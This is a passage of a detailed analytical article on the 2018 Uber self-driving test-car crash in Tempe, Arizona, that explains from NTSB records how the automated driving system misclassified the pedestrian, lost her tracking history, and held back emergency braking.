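# The 2018 Uber Test-Vehicle Death in Tempe and the Failure of Its Layered Safeguards

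## The crash, the test vehicle and its safeguards

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Hutchinson and Cook (2018), in *Woman killed by self-driving Uber car identified, as company suspends testing*, reported the next day that she appeared to be the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle. The vehicle was a Volvo sport utility vehicle (SUV) fitted with an automated driving system (ADS) by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the division that built and tested the company's self-driving cars. The system's hardware and software performed the whole driving task on routes the company had mapped beforehand. An Uber ATG employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when needed. The press usually calls this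 person a safety driver, while the investigators use the term operator.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for twenty months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the most complete account of it.

### The night of the crash

The operator left Uber's garage at 9:14 pm to run an established test route, according to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*. The route was an 11.2-mile loop through part of downtown Tempe, and by 9:58 pm the SUV was on its second lap. The ADS had been driving continuously for 19 minutes. Shortly before that stretch began, it had sounded an alert that it was disengaging. The operator took the wheel, noted the event on a dashboard tablet, and switched the system back on about ten seconds later.

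The SUV was heading north on North Mill Avenue, in the right-hand of two through lanes, at about 45 mph, which was the posted limit and the highest speed at which Uber ATG tested in Tempe. The northbound road widens there to 51 feet for two left-turn lanes. A landscaped median about 71 feet wide separates it from the southbound side. In 2018 the median contained a large brick X that looked like a footpath, although four signs prohibited crossing there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on, at Curry Road. The NTSB could not establish how Herzberg had reached the median. Few people walked along this stretch. The city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours that June, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number. After the crash the city replaced the brick path with rocks.

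Herzberg set out east from the median with the bicycle at her left side. The road was dry and the streetlights were on, including one on each side of the road within 60 feet of the point of impact. The NTSB changed its account of how well they lit her. In May 2018 it wrote that she had crossed where the streetlights did not shine directly on the road, and in the dashboard video she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. But investigators who went to the site at the same hour in the following days could see considerably better than the video suggests, and in 2019 the NTSB concluded that there was enough light for an operator to see her. The later finding deserves more weight than the video because it is based on what people could see at the site.

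The front of the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, almost at a right angle. Most or all of the drop from 45 mph occurred because the ADS was slowing for a planned right turn at Curry Road, not in response to Herzberg. The operator began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Herzberg died at the scene, and the operator was unhurt.

The official record contains little about Herzberg. Tempe's fire department told investigators that she had no home address, and the investigators could learn nothing about her day. A blood test found methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB considered a strong sign of impairment.

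### The vehicle and how it drove

The car was an ordinary 2017 Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber ATG's equipment, with the third row of seats removed to make space for computers. Its main sensors were lidar, radar and cameras. A single lidar unit on the roof measured distances in every direction, to a range of more than 100 metres, by timing the reflections of laser light. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, alternating between a narrow scan that reached 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65 metres. The cameras also covered the full circle, and they read traffic lights. The final report counts eleven cameras. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual studies behind it, gives the total as ten but lists eleven.

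The ADS would engage only on a route that Uber ATG had already mapped. To make a map, staff drove the route by hand while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, traffic signals, gradients and buildings. The ADS based its starting plan on the map, and the vehicle tracked its position by matching data from lidar and other sensors against it. The map could not include the people and vehicles on the road on a given night, so the software repeated a series of steps to deal with them as the car moved.

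When lidar, radar or a camera detected an object, the ADS began tracking it and calculating its heading and speed. It then labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. For most labels, the ADS assumed a typical goal. For example, it normally expected an object it had labelled a vehicle, in a traffic lane, to continue along that lane. It combined this goal with the object's tracking history, its stored earlier positions, to predict several possible paths. If a predicted path crossed the SUV's, the ADS changed the SUV's speed or steering, gradually if possible and abruptly if not.

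The planner responded only to the predicted paths, which depended on the labels, so the car might not slow down for an object in plain view of every sensor. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

### Why an unfinished system was on a public road

The NTSB calls the ADS "developmental", meaning that it was unfinished and its makers expected it to make mistakes. Uber ATG wanted to build a car that could drive itself without supervision within a defined area. In 2019 no manufacturer sold such a car, and Uber ATG's version still needed a person to oversee it.

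Uber ATG used its Tempe site to run test vehicles in autonomous mode and keep improving the software, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Operators recorded the system's errors and near misses, and engineers worked from the data. According to WRAL's *How a Self-Driving Uber Killed a Pedestrian in Arizona*, the programme began in Pittsburgh in September 2016 and expanded in February 2017 to Tempe, where good weather and wide roads attracted the company. By March 2018 the site had 40 test vehicles and 254 operators, working shifts that began as early as 5 am and ended as late as 3:30 am. The fleet had driven the loop on which Herzberg died about 50,000 times. Uber ATG kept the cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but did not restrict driving in the dark.

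Uber ATG's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. The test car struck something in only two. In one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic.

Any new product fails during development, but in the NTSB's analysis this case is different because the failures happen among people who have no part in the test. A developer therefore has to work out in advance how the system might fail and put other protections around it. The agency calls these protections layers of safety redundancy. A plainer word is safeguard, meaning any device, software function, person or procedure that can prevent or lessen the harm when something else goes wrong.

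### The safeguards

Six safeguards either stood between a software error and a pedestrian on Mill Avenue or could have done so.

- The ADS had its own hazard avoidance, which could brake or change course when a gradual adjustment would not prevent a collision.
- Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking (AEB), a function that brakes by itself when a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist is imminent, but it was inactive whenever the ADS was driving.
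- The operator had to monitor the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake pedal, ready to take control.
- A second operator, who until the autumn of 2017 had ridden in the front passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop, could have noticed a hazard or a colleague's lapse of attention.
- Supervisors could check on operators through video from a camera that faced into the cabin, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a company policy of doing so at random.
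- Arizona could have examined Uber ATG's testing plans before the cars went onto its roads, though it required no application from a developer that kept a person in the vehicle.

The NTSB found that there was no federal oversight of autonomous-vehicle testing at the time of the crash, and still none when its investigators wrote up their findings.

### The investigation and its records

The NTSB investigates transport accidents to find their probable causes and recommend changes. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the operator's inattention first and then failings at Uber ATG, but this is a safety finding and not a legal verdict.

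The agency published its evidence in stages, starting with a four-page preliminary report in May 2018. In November 2019 it released the docket, a public file of specialists' factual reports on the vehicle's automation, the company's operations, the operator, the car and the recorded video. Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) had quoted from the docket by 7 November. The board adopted the final report, which adds the analysis, findings and recommendations, on 19 November.

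The final report is more reliable where it differs from the preliminary report, but accounts of the crash from 2018 could draw on nothing later than the preliminary one. The preliminary report put the first detection at "about 6 seconds" before impact and the point when the system determined that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. The final figures are 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. The preliminary report also included the operator's statement that neither of her phones had been in use before the crash, which streaming records later contradicted.

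Much of the evidence came from companies with a stake in the outcome. Uber ATG, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation were all formal parties to the investigation. Party status gives investigators access to people who know the equipment. The group that examined the automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, Uber ATG's chief of staff and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. Uber ATG provided the ADS data and a playback of what the sensors registered.

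The NTSB could check some of this. Volvo's own control modules recorded the car's motion in the seconds around the impact, and those recordings agreed with Uber ATG's. The video and the operator's phone records also came from separate systems. There was no second recording of the labels and predicted paths that the ADS gave Herzberg, so the account of those depends on Uber ATG's data. Nothing in the published record suggests that the company altered the data, which reflect poorly on it. Volvo also simulated how its own emergency brake would have performed that night, and Uber ATG simulated how its revised software would have performed. Both results were favourable, and both should be treated with more caution than the recordings, at least until someone outside the company concerned has tested the same thing.

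When the ADS first detected Herzberg, the SUV was about 350 feet away with an unobstructed view of her. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 44 mph in roughly 70 feet. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no fault in the brakes. Yet the car hit her 5.6 seconds after first detecting her, and neither the software nor the person in the driver's seat had braked for her.

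## Why the software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross its path

The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but did not calculate that she was, or would be, even partly in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before. The NTSB published the rules the ADS used to make its forecasts and a record of the labels it gave her, so a reader can follow the error step by step.

### How a label became a path

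The ADS predicted an object's path from its tracking history and the typical goal for its label, and it revised the prediction whenever it detected the object in a new place. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, which is what most traffic does.

The ADS did not assign a goal to an object labelled "other" because it had no basis for predicting what an unknown object would do. It treated the object's current position as fixed. Even if the object was moving, the ADS counted it as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly in the SUV's path.

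The ADS also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, based on their measured speed and direction, but only while it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian.

The last rule was the most harmful. When the ADS changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history to generate new paths. The NTSB does not give Uber ATG's reason for this. Ignoring the history does protect against a common error, in which a tracker confuses two neighbouring objects and builds a path from the wrong one's positions. But it also meant that if the label changed when a person was halfway across a road, the ADS predicted their path as if they had just appeared.

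### What the ADS recorded

The table shows the ADS data from the first detection until the system recognised an emergency. The last column gives an estimate of Herzberg's actual position, in feet from the kerb of the median she had left. The next part of this section explains how to derive this estimate.

| Seconds before impact | Label (sensor) | Path the ADS predicted | Estimated true position |
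|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | 10 ft, turn lanes |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | 12 ft, turn lanes |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | 18 ft, turn lanes |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | 20 ft, entering the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left through lane | 20 to 27 ft, left through lane |
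| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | 27 ft, left through lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | 28 ft, left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | 34 ft, line between the through lanes |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the SUV's lane | 35 ft, SUV's lane |

The radar detected the object first and estimated its speed, but the ADS lost that estimate when the lidar took over 0.4 seconds later. The lidar registered a new, unknown object with no history and no measurable velocity, so the ADS predicted that it would stay where it was. The ADS kept the label "other" for one second, during which Herzberg walked nearly six feet.

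At 4.2 seconds before impact, the ADS used lidar data to classify the object as a vehicle. Because the classification had changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and again predicted that the object would stay still. By 3.9 seconds, it had a few new positions and had assigned the object a vehicle's goal. From these, it predicted that the object would travel north in the left through lane, next to the SUV and out of its way.

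Over the next second or so, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". Each switch erased her tracking history, and the ADS went back to predicting that she would stay still. Whenever a label held for a moment, the ADS predicted that she would continue along the left lane as a vehicle would. Neither prediction put her in the SUV's path, so the ADS did not slow down for her.

The ADS classified Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. This was closer to the truth than its earlier labels, since she was pushing a bicycle. But she was crossing the lane, and the ADS soon predicted that the bicycle would travel along it.

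At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS changed Herzberg's label back to "other". She was now partly in the SUV's lane, and the ADS planned to steer around her on the right. That plan made sense only if she was standing still, but she was walking from left to right, into the space it relied on. The plan remained valid for two more data points. At 1.2 seconds, the ADS labelled her a bicycle again, predicted that she would travel along the SUV's lane, and could no longer steer around her. It then detected an emergency but held back from braking.

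The ADS based even this late recognition on her current position. It did not predict in any recorded forecast that she would walk from one lane into the next.

The record does not fit the rules perfectly. A newly labelled bicycle was supposed to be able to receive a goal despite having no history, and at 1.2 seconds before impact it did. At 4.2 and 2.6 seconds, however, the system first predicted that the newly labelled object would remain static and assigned it a goal slightly later. The NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many factors beyond those it listed, and it does not explain this difference.

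### Where she was heading

A much simpler forecast, based on the assumption that the object would keep moving as it had been, would have worked. The NTSB did not publish this calculation, so the following is an estimate from the figures in its report.

The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site, with a 4-foot bicycle lane along the right edge and two 13.6-foot through lanes next to it. That left 19.8 feet for the two left-turn lanes forming beside the median. Measured from the median kerb, the left through lane ran from 19.8 to 33.4 feet, and the SUV's lane from 33.4 to 47 feet.

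Herzberg was about 10 feet from the kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. She covered 9.8 feet in those 1.7 seconds, a brisk walking pace of about 5.8 feet per second, or just under 4 mph.

The lidar sightings at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds come within or just before that interval's end, and at a steady pace they would have put her 12.3 and 18.1 feet from the kerb. A program that knew only those two positions, and assumed that she would keep going, would have placed her at the moment of impact at

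18.1 + (4.2 × 5.8) ≈ 42 feet.

This is inside the SUV's lane and about two feet to the right of its centre.

Two other pieces of evidence support the estimate. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when the ADS recorded an object partly in the SUV's lane, the same pace would put her at 33.6 feet, almost exactly on the line between the through lanes. The damage to the front of the SUV was slightly towards the passenger side, as expected if the SUV was near the middle of its lane.

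The result does not depend on measuring her speed precisely, because from 18.1 feet, any walking speed between about 3.6 and 6.9 feet per second would have put her somewhere in the SUV's lane 4.2 seconds later. The SUV was about to slow for its turn at Curry Road, but that does not matter much either. At a constant speed it would have arrived about 0.2 seconds sooner, when she was roughly a foot further left.

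The calculation starts from rounded figures, and its positions at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds are interpolated because the NTSB did not publish the lidar's measurements. Real measurements at that distance would also have contained some error. But the spacing of the data suggests a new reading about every tenth of a second, so the software probably had around ten positions to average over that second rather than two.

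The SUV was about 260 feet from the point of impact 4.2 seconds before the collision. Stopping from 45 mph in that distance takes steady braking of roughly 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Uber ATG allowed the ADS to brake at up to 7 m/s², so a correct forecast at that moment would have let the SUV stop with ordinary braking.

### Which fault mattered most

The design had three separate faults. The software's classification of objects was unstable, it discarded their tracking history, and it did not account for people crossing between crosswalks. Correcting only one of these faults would have had very different results on Mill Avenue depending on which one was corrected.

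The ADS would probably have predicted the crossing if it had labelled Herzberg correctly and consistently. Its existing rules allowed it to predict a midblock crossing from the observed movement of anyone it continuously labelled a pedestrian. If it had recognised her as a pedestrian 5.2 seconds before impact and kept that label, it would have needed no new goal and no change in how it handled history. A consistent but wrong label would not have helped. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS continuously labelled her a bicycle. She moved almost six feet sideways in that second, but the ADS still predicted that the bicycle would continue straight ahead in the left lane.

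During that second, the ADS had a short history for the "bicycle" and used it, yet the lane-following goal seems to have outweighed it, so discarding the history was probably not the whole problem. Keeping every earlier position through every change of label would have given the software a longer and clearer record of sideways movement. This would have sufficed only if the software could also predict a path from the measured movement alone, whatever the label. The constant-speed estimate suggests that the ADS would then not have needed to work out what the pedestrian was.

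Adding a midblock-crossing goal would have changed nothing by itself that night, because the goal would have applied only to pedestrians and the ADS never classified Elaine Herzberg as one. If the ADS had also classified her correctly, it could have predicted a crossing immediately, without first observing her movement.

A person's distance from a crosswalk probably affected the goal the ADS assigned to them, but had no direct effect on whether it labelled them a pedestrian. The prediction rules cover people who are away from a crosswalk and labelled as pedestrians, and the NTSB's analysis says that the system could identify pedestrians. Some accounts nevertheless merge the labelling fault with the missing goal. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One NTSB passage can be read the same way, since it says that the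 ADS never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

It is less clear why the software mislabeled Herzberg. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is hard for any ADS. Every label in the record came from the radar or the lidar. The ADS's forward camera and the dashboard camera both show her only from about two seconds before the impact. For most of the approach, then, the software may have had little more to classify than the outline of a person beside a bicycle, seen from the side. This inference would explain the alternating labels but would not excuse how the software used them.

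### A limit of the design

The ADS recorded no sensor or system failure, and the evidence supports that record. Technicians had calibrated the sensors five days earlier. The lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 328 feet (100 metres) from the point of impact. According to the NTSB, the lidar had a range of at least 100 metres. The sensors therefore detected her about when they should have, and the software then processed the detections according to its rules.

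If a sensor or the data recording had failed, the ADS would have disengaged with an audible alert and handed control back to the operator. The wrong forecast set off no such alert because nothing in the system had stopped working. Safety standards now treat hazards that come from the limits of a system's intended function separately from malfunctions.

Uber ATG also had reason to expect jaywalkers, although its software assigned them no goal. Its operators trained on a closed course with motorised dummies that represented pedestrians, including jaywalkers, and the NTSB's operations report lists jaywalkers among the training situations. Operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they had met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves. The final report calls these encounters routine in one place and occasional in another.

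The NTSB concluded that people crossing midblock were a foreseeable risk of testing in a city, and that Uber ATG had not managed the risk adequately. In Uber ATG's defence, the stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injury in the previous ten years, and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. But those trips are weak evidence about a rare situation, since few of them can have involved someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night, directly in front of the car, and the NTSB does not say how the ADS dealt with the jaywalkers it did meet.

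### The revised software

Uber ATG changed both prediction rules that had failed. The ADS could now assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It also kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and generated paths from all of those positions and the object's possible goals. The company also changed how the system combined data from its sensors.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ATG then estimated what difference the changes would have made by running the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. The original software classified her as "other" at the same moment.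 If the result is right, the sensors had collected enough information to recognise her, but the older software failed to use it.

The developer ran the simulation itself, replaying a crash its engineers already knew in detail. Showing that software handles a past crash is much easier than showing that it will handle a future one.

The simulation also cannot show which change was responsible for the better result. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that the September version contained other changes besides those it describes. Neither of the new prediction rules would have produced the correct label, so something in the classification had improved too, but the published account gives little detail about what it was.

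A single replay also does not show how often the new software would brake for people who were not about to step in front of the vehicle. Uber ATG told investigators that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, while the SUV had been traveling at 45 mph on Mill Avenue.

### Tracking objects of uncertain class today

Researchers now treat uncertainty about an object's class as a problem in its own right. In their survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) write that prediction software typically uses only the most likely class for each object, which can cause errors when two classes look alike, such as bicycles and motorcycles. They describe an alternative in which the software receives the probability of every class. For Herzberg, the forecast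 might then have kept some weight on "pedestrian" throughout, instead of switching entirely from one class to another. In the study that tried this, predictions improved when the classification was uncertain.

A more radical option is to predict movement without deciding what is moving. The software divides a top-down view of the scene into small cells and estimates the motion of whatever occupies each one. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that this covers every region of the scene, not only the objects that a detector recognises. According to Wang and colleagues, the drawbacks are that the software no longer accounts for individual objects and their typical behaviour, and that it needs a lot of computing power.

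Other trackers keep following an object when its label changes. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports that, in tests of a roadside lidar system, labels shifted between classes within a single track. The system chose the label that had lasted longest, which was correct for 47 of 48 tracks. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, whose narrow outline resembled a pedestrian's. The paper proposes adding a memory that favours the most probable class over the whole track, which is nearly the reverse of Uber ATG's old rule.

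In much of this work, an object's class still influences the forecast, often for good reasons. The tracker in *CANMOT* (2026) sets its uncertainty about movement separately for each class, partly because steering limits how far a vehicle can move sideways. That should help when the class is right, but it could make tracking worse for a pedestrian mislabelled as a vehicle. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (Schischka, Gosala and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods usually assume a fixed list of classes and good-quality perception, and proposes a system that can learn new classes over time.

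The history may also be unreliable. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, point out that most forecasting models learn from clean, hand-checked tracks, while real trackers produce noisy ones. They give the model each past position of a pedestrian as a spread of possible positions, which combines how precisely the detector located each candidate with how far apart the candidates are when several could be the same person. This improved forecasts on real tracker output from two video datasets. The method does not cover recovery after a tracker mistakes one object for another, and that mistake is the closest equivalent to the resets on Mill Avenue.

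Companies with driverless cars on the road publish little about how their software handles these cases, but one crash has given a partial view. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds, then lost track of them two seconds before the impact. After that it recognised a pedestrian only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before the impact.

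## Why the system did not brake in an emergency

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS calculated that the SUV was about to hit the object it had just labelled a bicycle. The car was about 22 metres (72 feet) from Herzberg and travelling at 43.2 mph. Full braking could have stopped it in slightly less than that distance, but the ADS did not brake. The software was following the rules Uber ATG had written for emergencies, and nothing had malfunctioned.

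### The rules

According to the NTSB, the ADS treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is how fast the braking force builds up or falls away, which a passenger feels as a jolt.

Braking at 7 m/s² slows a car by nearly 16 mph every second, and is a little over three quarters of the deceleration Tempe police measured for the SUV on that road. The jerk limit was stricter. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so a situation could count as an emergency because braking had to build up faster than that, even if it did not have to be especially hard.

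The ADS then went through these steps:

1. It detected that avoiding a collision would take braking beyond one of the limits.
2. It began action suppression, a one-second period in which it held back the braking it had planned. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path. The operator could also take control, but the ADS gave her no alert that the second had begun.
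3. If the operator had not taken over and the hazard remained, it worked out whether braking within the limits would prevent the collision.
4. If so, it braked, as hard as the limits allowed.
5. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to lower the speed of the impact, which engineers call mitigation.

In an emergency, Uber ATG relied mainly on the operator. The company expected her to intervene when a collision was truly imminent, but not when the software had merely misjudged something. She had to tell the two apart by watching the road, because the ADS did not alert her to a possible collision until step 5.

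### The last second and a half

At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the ADS did not yet consider the situation an emergency, because it still planned to steer around Herzberg.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the steering plan no longer worked. Avoiding the collision required braking or steering beyond the system's limits, so action suppression began. Over the next second, the SUV covered nearly 19 of its remaining 22 metres. Its speed fell from 43.2 to 40.5 mph only because it was slowing for a planned turn.

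The suppression period ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was between three and four metres from Herzberg, the operator had not taken control, and no braking within the system's limits could prevent the collision. The automated driving system therefore sounded its first alert about Herzberg and planned a gradual slowdown.

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the ADS. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes a slight communication delay that leaves it unclear whether the slowdown had started by then. Perhaps it had, because the recorded speed dropped by 1.5 mph in that last fraction of a second, about three times the earlier rate. Any slowdown made almost no difference to the impact speed.

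### What one second without braking does

Step 4 looks like a genuine emergency brake with a short delay. Some arithmetic shows that it could rarely have worked as one.

A car travelling at 19.3 m/s, the SUV's speed when suppression began, needs 39.5 metres to stop for a stationary object if it brakes within the limits. It travels 24.7 metres while the braking builds up to 7 m/s², slowing to 14.4 m/s, and another 14.8 metres before it stops. At its original speed, the car would cover the full 39.5 metres in just over two seconds. Once the gap is shorter than that, the car cannot stop in time without exceeding a limit, and the situation is an emergency for the ADS.

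Now take the most favourable case, in which the ADS recognises the emergency at the moment the gap falls below 39.5 metres. After one second without braking, 20.2 metres are left. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of at least

19.3² ÷ (2 × 20.2) ≈ 9.2 m/s², or 0.94 g.

By the time the ADS's design allowed it to brake, stopping before the impact would have required slightly more than the 0.92 g of deceleration that the SUV's brakes could produce.

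The same reasoning holds at any speed. If avoiding a collision already takes more braking than the limits allow, it takes even more after a second without braking. The ADS could reach step 4 only if the hazard eased during that second, for example if a car ahead sped up again, a pedestrian stepped back, or the ADS found a way around. Otherwise, it went to step 5, the alert and gradual slowdown.

### What braking could have achieved

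The table shows how fast the SUV would have been going at the point of impact on Mill Avenue under different rules, estimated from the recorded speeds. Its actual speed there was 39 mph. The estimates assume that the brakes respond without delay and ignore the slowing already under way for the turn.

| Braking | Begun 1.5 s before impact (28 m away) | Begun 1.2 s before impact (22 m away) |
|---|---|---|
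| Original limits: 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | About 30 mph | About 35 mph |
| Jerk limit adopted after the crash: 7 m/s², jerk 20 m/s³ | About 14 mph | About 24 mph |
| Full braking at 0.92 g | Stops after 21 m | Stops after 21 m |

Uber ATG changed the jerk limit when it revised the software. The middle row is based on the assumption that the deceleration limit stayed at 7 m/s², since the NTSB mentions no change to it.

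Removing action suppression, the system's one-second wait before braking, and allowing braking to mitigate a collision would have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph, to roughly 35 mph, if the jerk limit had stayed at 5 m/s³. The brakes would not have reached the permitted 7 m/s² within 22 metres. Steady, gentle braking at 3 m/s² from the same moment would also have led to an impact at roughly 35 mph. Action suppression has nevertheless attracted most of the criticism. Jeff Kaufman's *Uber Self-Driving Crash*, a blog post from the week the NTSB opened its docket, criticizes the car for waiting a whole second without even braking gently.

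The higher jerk limit makes a much larger difference. An impact at 24 mph has less than 40 per cent of the energy of one at 39 mph, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. The SUV would also have arrived about 0.2 seconds later, but Herzberg would have walked little more than a foot in that time, probably too little to clear the front of the SUV.

By calculation, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car with about a metre to spare. But *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* points out that a gentle impact or none would require the system to decide and apply the brakes instantly, which no real system does. A delay of 0.2 seconds would have meant an impact at about 15 mph. Unrestricted brakes would very likely have made the collision far less violent, but nobody can say with confidence that they would have prevented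 it.

The 1.5-second column shows the effect of the 0.3 seconds the ADS used on the steering plan. With the later jerk limit, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed by another 10 mph.

### Was emergency braking switched off?

Many accounts of the crash say that Uber had simply disabled the car's emergency braking. This claim comes from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, which relayed Uber's explanation that emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. The report defined emergency braking as deceleration above 6.5 m/s² and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator.

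The final report replaced all of this with the rules above. The ADS could brake at up to 7 m/s², much harder than drivers normally do, and could do so in an emergency if a collision was still avoidable after the one-second wait. It did have an alert, but only after the wait.

Press reports also confused two decisions about emergency braking, which concerned different equipment and had different technical grounds. Fortune (2018) wrote that Uber disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Volvo's system was inactive, but the *Preliminary Report* gives that reason for disabling emergency braking in Uber's own driving system.

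In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* and the discussion beneath it, Brad Templeton (2018) questioned whether "disabled" was the right word, arguing that there was no switch for emergency braking. He compared the case with early emergency brakes, whose low-resolution radar picked up echoes from bridges and overhead signs as well as from stopped cars. A car that braked for every echo would have stopped at each bridge, so engineers made the systems ignore stationary objects. Templeton doubted that this amounted to disabling a working brake. A reader replied that if you have something and turn it off, you have disabled it.

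The software's rules included a way to brake hard, so emergency braking was not switched off by design. But a real hazard that lasted longer than a second could not trigger hard braking under those rules, so "switched off" is nearly right as a description of the result.

### The case for waiting

Uber ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the ADS detected a hazard that did not exist and the car made an extreme manoeuvre in response. An unfinished system produces many false alarms, and a car that stops suddenly on an open road without cause endangers whoever is behind it.

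Internal figures from March 2017, a year before the crash, give some idea of how roughly the cars drove. Anand reported in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* that they averaged two miles between "bad experiences" on Scottsdale Road in Arizona and seven miles on a loop at Arizona State University. Uber used the term for hard braking, forceful jerks and anything else that might startle a passenger, so only some of these events can have been false alarms. The figures cover a single week, and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in the article, warned against drawing conclusions from so little data. Still, at those rates an 11-mile lap of the crash route would have included between one and six such events.

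In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation of Uber ATG in which employees said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects and stopped the car. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the cars stopped for actual branches in the road.

Real emergencies are also rare, which makes the trade-off harder than it looks in hindsight. The fleet drove about 560,000 miles on trips around the crash route. If the ADS had raised a false emergency once every 1,000 miles, a hypothetical rate, it would have braked hard needlessly about 560 times on that route, compared with one recorded pedestrian death there. Uber ATG's actual rate is not public. Other vehicles had rear-ended the test cars 25 times, a type of crash that needless braking can cause, but the NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed hard braking.

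In a November 2017 email obtained by Business Insider, the engineers announced that the car would no longer make emergency manoeuvres on its own. They wrote that such manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

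The email describes a broader ban than the one-second wait in the NTSB's account. The design may have changed by March, or the email may have left out the details.

Others have inferred from the timing that Uber chose gentler braking to make rides smoother. Two days before the email, Uber ATG's product team had circulated a document asking for no more than one bad experience per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. According to Business Insider's sources, managers also wanted to impress the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth ride. Templeton considered the pressure for smoothness the root of the decision. Business Insider relied on seven current and former employees, several of them plainly unhappy with their managers, whereas the email is documentary evidence and the reason given in it is safety. Gentler braking served both purposes, so the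 timing cannot show which one led to the decision.

The engineers' argument has a weak point whichever motive lay behind it. If the operator is alert, suppression does little harm, because she brakes for real hazards and the car ignores imaginary ones. If she is not alert, suppression still prevents needless stops, but nobody brakes when the hazard is real. The email gave a late takeover by the operator as a reason to hold the brakes back, but a pedestrian most needs the car to brake when the operator takes over late.

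### The NTSB's judgement

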